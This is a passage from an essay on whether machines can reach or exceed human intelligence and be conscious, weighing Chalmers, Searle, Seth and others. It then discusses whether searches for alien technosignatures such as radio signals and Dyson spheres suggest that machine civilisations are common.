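The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave two arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is based on emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves:

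1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of the brain would be a human-level AI.

Human-level AI will therefore exist one day, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

Chalmers's premise is that the brain is a machine, as every other organ seems to be. He means a system whose parts obey laws. Someone who thinks a non-physical mind steers the brain could reject this premise. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind but doesn't consider the matter closed.

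He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as you like. Penrose disagrees, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that use the same quantum processes. Rees's argument would still hold, because such a device wouldn't be alive, even though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer.

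The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block dispute the third premise, arguing that an emulation could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, and he also avoids the problem by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. To exceed that level, engineers would have to run the copy faster or modify it.

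Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The argument's weak point is that our intelligence may have required a long series of unlikely accidents. If it did, the fact that it happened once is little evidence of how hard it is to repeat, because only a species that had been so lucky could ask the question.

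Today's leading AI systems came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possibility besides these two routes. Their abilities are therefore evidence for his conclusion even if both of his arguments fail.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers also argues that an emulation would be conscious. In his thought experiment, a tiny device learns to copy everything a neuron does in response to its inputs, then takes that neuron's place. More devices replace the other neurons until no living ones remain. Each device sends the signals its neuron would have sent, so the person behaves as before and still claims to be conscious.

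Consciousness might vanish suddenly during this process, fade gradually or remain throughout. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would have to end a person's whole experience, which Chalmers considers extremely unlikely. If it faded, the person might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would remain, and that it depends on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of.

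Seth describes several replies. Block says that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living tissue, we should expect it to fade, and people often fail to notice changes in their own experience. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anyone could make the replacement parts. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Neurons also seem to fire some impulses to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a device that copied their firing would have to track their chemistry too. Seth thinks we learn little about the real world by imagining a replacement that may be impossible.

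This debate has little bearing on intelligence. The thought experiment assumes that the devices preserve the person's behaviour, so by Legg and Hutter's definition they also preserve the person's intelligence. Cao's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to emulate a brain, but a machine can match a person's results without copying any neurons, as a calculator does in arithmetic.

### What critics say silicon lacks

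In his 1984 Reith Lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle argued that the behaviour of the brain's parts causes mental processes, much as other organs cause other biological processes. He thought a computer lacks this causal power because a program only manipulates symbols according to rules. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back. He understands none of his answers, even though they could be as good as a native speaker's.

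Many functionalists reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle accepted that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could have a mind, but he didn't identify the feature of neurons that provides those powers.

The feature Seth names is self-maintenance. He thinks that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and that it evolved to do this mainly to keep the body alive. On his account, emotions and moods are the brain's predictions about how well the body is doing. Even single cells maintain themselves by continually rebuilding their own parts and boundaries, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A computer doesn't produce or repair itself, and its calculations don't keep it in existence.

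Seth also builds on Hinton's point that computers must use a lot of energy to make programs exactly copyable. He suspects that brains use too little energy for that. If so, what they compute can't be separated from their particular cells, and no one could copy a mind onto a chip. A chip might still get equally good results by another method.

Seth doesn't claim that only carbon-based life can be conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Nasuto and Bishop are stricter than Seth. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), they argued in 2011 that even living neurons would not give a computer a grasp of meaning if the neurons served only as components and no longer maintained themselves as part of an organism.

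Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their theory biological computationalism. They accept that the brain computes, but think it does so in a way that digital machines don't. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, describes three differences:

- Brains combine sudden events, such as impulses, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and each affects the other.
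- Brains have no clear boundary between software and hardware. A change in an ion channel can alter the computation itself, whereas a program gives the same answer on any working chip.
- A limited energy supply shapes what a brain can represent and how it learns.

Milinkovic thinks a machine might need all three to be conscious, though engineers could perhaps build them from non-living materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) points out that he and Aru don't fully explain why these features should produce consciousness. The features might just be how evolution happened to build conscious animals.

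### Which arguments apply to intelligence

Seth argues that a simulation might be enough for intelligence even if it isn't enough for consciousness. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. Similarly, a proof that a computer finds is still a proof, whether or not the computer understood it. Searle concedes a similar point in his Chinese room argument, where the man's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's without his understanding the language. Milinkovic also accepts that digital systems can become more capable.

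Some versions of the biological view do apply to intelligence. Seth thinks some abilities may depend on activity that only living matter can produce and no computer can simulate well enough. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a related view, that computers can't become sophisticated enough to be conscious without something like a metabolism. He doesn't find this view entirely compelling.

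Claims that intelligence depends on living tissue can be tested, and machine performance has already ruled out the broadest ones. Machines without living tissue have played Go better than any person and settled the invariant subspace problem, so neither requires it. The proof is correct even if real mathematical thought requires consciousness. In that case, either the machines are conscious or they found the proof without real mathematical thought.

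Machines are still poor at household chores and at judging which research questions are worth pursuing. These failures are weak evidence that living tissue matters for such tasks, because training methods could explain them equally well.

A more technical argument is that digital computers aren't precise enough to copy a brain exactly. A neuron's voltage can take any value within its range, while a digital computer has to round every number. If the brain is chaotic, as the weather is, these rounding errors will make a simulation drift away from the brain it copies. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that weather models also drift from the real atmosphere but still reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes. Similarly, an intelligent machine would need to reason well, but not to have exactly the thoughts that a particular brain would have had.

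### What life might contribute

Life could be useful for intelligence without being necessary. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information that cells, brains and machines all have to some degree. It maps these systems by features such as how complex their computations are and how much they depend on growth and development. Known systems cluster in a few areas and leave large gaps. Solé and colleagues don't think the gaps on their map of brainless systems mark impossible kinds of cognition, because evolution has produced only some designs and laboratories tend to build what they already know how to build. But the maps show only relative positions, so we can't infer from the size of a gap how many kinds of mind could fill it.

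Their clearest example of problem-solving without a brain is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads out as a network of tubes. In a maze with food at several points, it ends up connecting the food by short routes. Solé and colleagues describe this as keeping down the total energy lost in the tubes, where for each tube:

energy lost = ½ × (length ÷ conductivity) × flow²

When a slime mould grows through a maze, a tube that is twice as long loses twice as much energy at the same flow. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow and conduct better, so the flow gradually concentrates in short, wide ones. This results from the organism's growth within the maze walls, without any calculation. An ordinary computer can solve the equation that describes this process, so the slime mould has a different method but no ability that machines lack.

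In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) define intelligence as reaching a goal by whatever means are available, and find it at every level of the body. Tadpoles with an eye grafted onto the tail can learn to respond to what that eye sees, even though its nerve runs to the spinal cord instead of the brain. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tube. When researchers make the cells abnormally large, fewer of them build the same tube, and a single enormous cell will bend around itself to form it.

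A computer chip has no comparable way to adapt if someone rearranges its parts. Pezzulo and Levin recommend that engineers give machines some of these abilities, for example by building them from parts that pursue goals of their own and by letting them continually rebuild their skills. That advice makes sense only if the abilities don't require living tissue. (Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that works on AI inspired by biology.)

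Computers that use living neurons as components might also need less energy. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the brain with El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs a second on 29.6 megawatts. They estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ on 20 watts, which would make it roughly 850,000 times as efficient. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, the ratio falls to about 850. Either ratio would save a great deal of energy if engineers could achieve it with neurons in a dish, but Schottlender and colleagues say that the field is still at an early stage.

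### Why consciousness matters, and why it is hard to test

Rees's conclusion about what machines will achieve could be true even if no machine ever feels anything. But Butler called machines our successors, and most people would want their successors to be conscious. If unconscious machines replaced us, they might explain the whole universe with no one there to appreciate it. Chalmers points out that the question is even more personal for someone who hopes to live on as a computer emulation, because if the emulation isn't conscious, that person has arguably died. Treating machines as tools could be just as serious a mistake if they can suffer, because copying them could multiply the suffering millions of times.

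Thought experiments can't show whether we are more likely to attribute consciousness wrongly or to deny it wrongly. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient whose doctors replace a part of the brain essential for consciousness with a chip that processes information the same way. The patient still reports being conscious. A functionalist would believe the report, while someone who thinks living tissue matters in itself would have to doubt it. No experiment could decide between them, because every test of consciousness ultimately relies on what people say or do, and the patient would say and do the same things whether conscious or not.

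This problem has already arisen with a blind patient. Researchers used electrodes in the patient's visual cortex to produce simple visual experiences, which they know about only from the patient's descriptions. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives have artificial brain parts and behave normally. He may be right about what people will believe, but both sides predict normal behaviour, so it can't show which is correct. Introspection doesn't help much either. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) cites Block's argument that introspection can't reveal whether our own consciousness comes from the brain's computations or from the "meat" that carries them out.

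Experiments could test a more specific claim, that living tissue matters because it processes information in a way that no machine can. Researchers would have to find a feature unique to living things and show that consciousness disappears without it. So far they have shown at most one of these two things for any feature. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way dendrites combine signals, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine them in the same way. Other features of the brain look extremely hard to build into a machine, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them.

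## What the search for alien intelligence can show

If intelligence doesn't depend on living tissue, machines may already have replaced biological minds on planets older than ours. Many stars formed billions of years before the Sun, so life around them could have had a long head start. Astronomers took an interest in this possibility because it affects where to search for alien intelligence and what to look for. A civilisation a billion years old would also have had time to discover the limits of machine intelligence.

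### Why most minds might be machines

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) estimated that the first rocky planets around Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the oldest civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old, or four to five billion in our own galaxy. Nobody knows how long civilisations last, because the only known example is humanity, which has had radio for little more than a century. Dick suggested that a technological civilisation is biological for its first hundred years, becomes a mixture of biology and machinery over the next several hundred, and is mostly artificial after a thousand.

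Dick based this on what he called the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He argued that a society that passes up the chance risks losing out to one that takes it. Dick admitted that there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth, so the principle is a conjecture. In *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, a book extract published in The Daily Beast, Jaime Green objects that Dick equates cultural progress with technological progress, leaving out the arts and caring for people. The principle also depends on competition, so a planet with a single government could decide to stop improving intelligence.

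Rees and Livio reached a similar conclusion from the limits of organic brains, arguing in Scientific American that we are unlikely to detect an alien intelligence in the "brief sliver of time" when it is still organic. They expect to find machines in deep space, because machines need no air or water and may prefer to build large structures in zero gravity.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Suppose that each civilisation spends 1,000 years in a biological technological phase, followed by a billion years as machines. If civilisations have been arising at a steady rate for long enough, the chance that one picked at random today is biological is:

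1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1 in a million

Dick gave the same figure. The arithmetic assumes that every biological civilisation produces machines and that the machines last. If only a share p of them do, B is the length of the biological phase and M the length of the machine phase, then:

biological share = B ÷ (B + p × M)

| Civilisations that produce lasting machines | How long the machines last | Chance that a civilisation is biological |
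|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion years | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion years | 1 in 2 |
| All | 4,000 years | 1 in 5 |

Long-lived biological civilisations would change the result too. If one civilisation in ten never built such machines and survived for 100 million years, about 1 in 90 of the civilisations existing at any given time would be biological, even if the others became machines that lasted a billion years.

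Nobody has observed any of these numbers, so the one-in-a-million figure is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The figure also doesn't measure ability, since machines no cleverer than people would dominate the count just as much if they lasted a billion years.

### What astronomers have looked for

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch, "Where is everybody?" The question became known as the Fermi paradox. A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross our galaxy in about a million years, so a civilisation with a billion-year head start would have had plenty of time to reach us. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that such a civilisation would send machines that copy themselves, and concluded from their absence that there are no other civilisations. Long-lived machines make the paradox harder to explain, because they could survive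 journeys that would kill living things.

Radio searches have not found alien intelligence. *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (Space Daily, 2026) describes how two groups of radio telescopes watched a possible ocean planet for a full orbit and logged more than 20 million detections, none of which came from the planet. *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reports a similar result for a comet from outside the solar system. In September 2026, one signal from a search of 33 planetary systems caught astronomers' attention, but *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) reports that there were still no concrete signs of alien life.

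Portal Vigília's *Cientistas intensificam a busca por tecnoassinaturas alienígenas no Cosmos* (2026) describes a survey by the South African telescope MeerKAT that covered almost two trillion stars. But a survey can detect only signals that are strong enough, at the right frequency and arriving while the telescope is pointing the right way. A transmitter a thousand times further away has to be a million times more powerful for its signal to arrive equally strong.

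Waste heat is harder to avoid than radio signals, because any machine that uses energy eventually releases it as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that surround their star with solar collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that he meant a swarm of separate collectors, since a solid shell would be unstable. The swarm would absorb starlight and give off infrared.

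In 2024 a Swedish-led team searched about five million stars for this infrared glow and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the stars were otherwise ordinary and could not clearly explain the extra infrared. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth, examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. The older telescope's images had been too blurry to separate the two.

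The 2024 team had considered this risk but underestimated it. The chance that a suitable galaxy lay close enough behind any one star was about 1.2 in 100,000. The team applied this chance to the 200,000 stars with measurable infrared, which gives two or three coincidences. However, some stars might have been in that group only because of the galaxies behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives 60 coincidences, although other checks would have removed many of them. Zackrisson and colleagues think background galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

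Other astronomers have searched whole galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the light from the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, then checked whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit. To test the method, they added simulated Dyson swarms to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4% to 5% of the starlight.

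The light from each of the 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm. If 2.3% of all galaxies had swarms and the search could detect every one, a random sample of 129 would contain none about 5% of the time. Curtis and colleagues allowed for swarms they might have missed and concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

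Smaller projects would escape notice. In typical galaxies with little star formation and no bright central black hole, the upper limit on the share of starlight a warm swarm could be absorbing was 0.3%. For a galaxy 30 billion times as bright as the Sun, that is still the output of 90 million Suns.

The most efficient computers might be too cold for these searches to detect. By Landauer's formula, a computer at 30 kelvin can erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin. But each square metre of its surface gives off only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so a sphere around the same star would have to be 100 times as wide. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that civilisations short of building material would therefore run warm, while those trying to make their energy last would run cold. Cold swarms would glow at longer wavelengths, and Curtis and colleagues' limits apply only above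 about 100 kelvin.

### Why we might see nothing

Technological species may be rare. Rees and Livio mention the idea of a "great filter", a step that almost no life gets past, such as the origin of life or the change from single cells to complex bodies. If that step is behind us, we may be alone in the galaxy, and the silence is no evidence about what machines can become.

The filter could also lie ahead, if civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026, *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*) calculate that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact means technological civilisations last at most about 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper limit under their most optimistic assumptions about life, not a prediction. If civilisations lasted 5,000 years and were biological for 1,000 of them, one in five would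 be biological at any given time.

Perhaps civilisations last but are detectable only briefly. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) assumes that technology grows exponentially and that we can recognise only a certain range of it:

years detectable = ln(K_max ÷ K_min) ÷ α

K_max and K_min are the most and least advanced technology we could detect, and α is the yearly growth rate. If K_max is a million times K_min, a civilisation is detectable for about 100 years when α is 0.14 and about 14 years when α is 1. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, allows that safety bans or disasters could lengthen this period.

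A civilisation could plausibly be detectable by radio for only a short time, since it might soon replace radio with something better. This argument is weaker for waste heat. If humanity's energy use multiplied by about 2.7 each year, it would match the Sun's output in about 31 years. The heat would then be visible for as long as people kept using that much energy.

Rees and Livio prefer the idea that machines stay quiet. Natural selection favoured aggression in some animals, but machines that people design needn't inherit it, and they might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". This could easily be true of one civilisation but is harder to believe of all of them. If a thousand had arisen in our galaxy and each had a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. With only ten civilisations, it would be about 90%. The explanation is therefore most plausible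 if machine civilisations are also rare.

We might also fail to recognise machines that are already in view. Efficiently compressed messages look like random noise, as the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf (2016) points out in *Where do minds belong?*, so the sky could seem silent even if machines were communicating. This idea is hard to test because an empty sky would look the same.

### Whether machines take over, and whether they feel anything

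Scharf also doubts that machines normally replace biological minds. Afflictor's *Is Biological Intelligence Really A Universal Dead-End* quotes him asking whether living things are compelled to become ever smarter, and suggesting that a species might return to "a quieter but more efficient, organic existence". According to *Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* (2016), a summary of his essay, he thinks machines might never match the energy efficiency of brains. If so, a machine civilisation could spread through its galaxy, go back to an improved form of biology, and lose interest in space because living bodies need suitable planets.

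The point about efficiency is weak, because chips are still far from their physical limits and a star supplies more energy than most projects could use. Scharf's doubt about whether species keep pursuing intelligence is more serious. Even so, if only one civilisation in a thousand chose machines and they lasted a billion years, machine civilisations would outnumber biological ones by a thousand to one. Biology would be the norm only if machines usually died out or turned back into living things fairly soon. Scharf later told Green that a machine era was possible but not inevitable.

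The philosopher Susan Schneider accepts that the greatest intelligences are probably artificial but questions whether they would be conscious. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020, first published in 2016), she shares Searle's and Seth's doubts about whether silicon can support consciousness. She adds that engineers might avoid making conscious machines because using them as workers could amount to slavery.

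Schneider's most original argument is about efficiency. People need conscious attention mainly for new and difficult tasks, while an experienced driver on a familiar road barely thinks about driving. A superintelligence might have mastered everything and so have no use for consciousness. If Schneider is right, consciousness may exist for only a short part of the universe's history. But there would always be unproved theorems and unfinished experiments, so even a superintelligence would face new problems. We don't know whether a machine would need consciousness to deal with them.

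### Why the silence is weak evidence

Searches for Dyson spheres look for enormous energy use, which isn't the same as great intelligence. A billion machines of human-level ability, each using 20 kilowatts, would need 20 trillion watts, which is about as much power as humanity uses now and about a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. Together, they might count as a superintelligence, but none of these surveys could detect their heat from another star.

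The silence would count strongly against Rees only if we would probably have noticed highly intelligent machines by now. Suppose we had a 90% chance of seeing nothing if such machines are possible, and a 99% chance if they aren't. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that they are impossible should then raise it only to 52%. These percentages are invented, but they show how little the silence should change our minds if we expected it either way.

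Our own existence is weak evidence of how common intelligent life is, because we would find at least one example, ourselves, whether the galaxy contained millions of others or none. Humans also haven't completed the transition from biological to machine intelligence that Dick described, so we have no example of machines that outlasted their makers.

Even a discovery might not settle how intelligent machines can become. A confirmed Dyson sphere would prove that someone could collect a star's energy, but they might use it for heating or transport rather than computing. Rees wrote in Nautilus that few people would put the chance of a search succeeding above 1%, and that any signal would probably be a by-product or malfunction of a machine far beyond our understanding. The signal could show that the machine existed and roughly how much power it used, but we might not be able to tell what it was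 thinking about.
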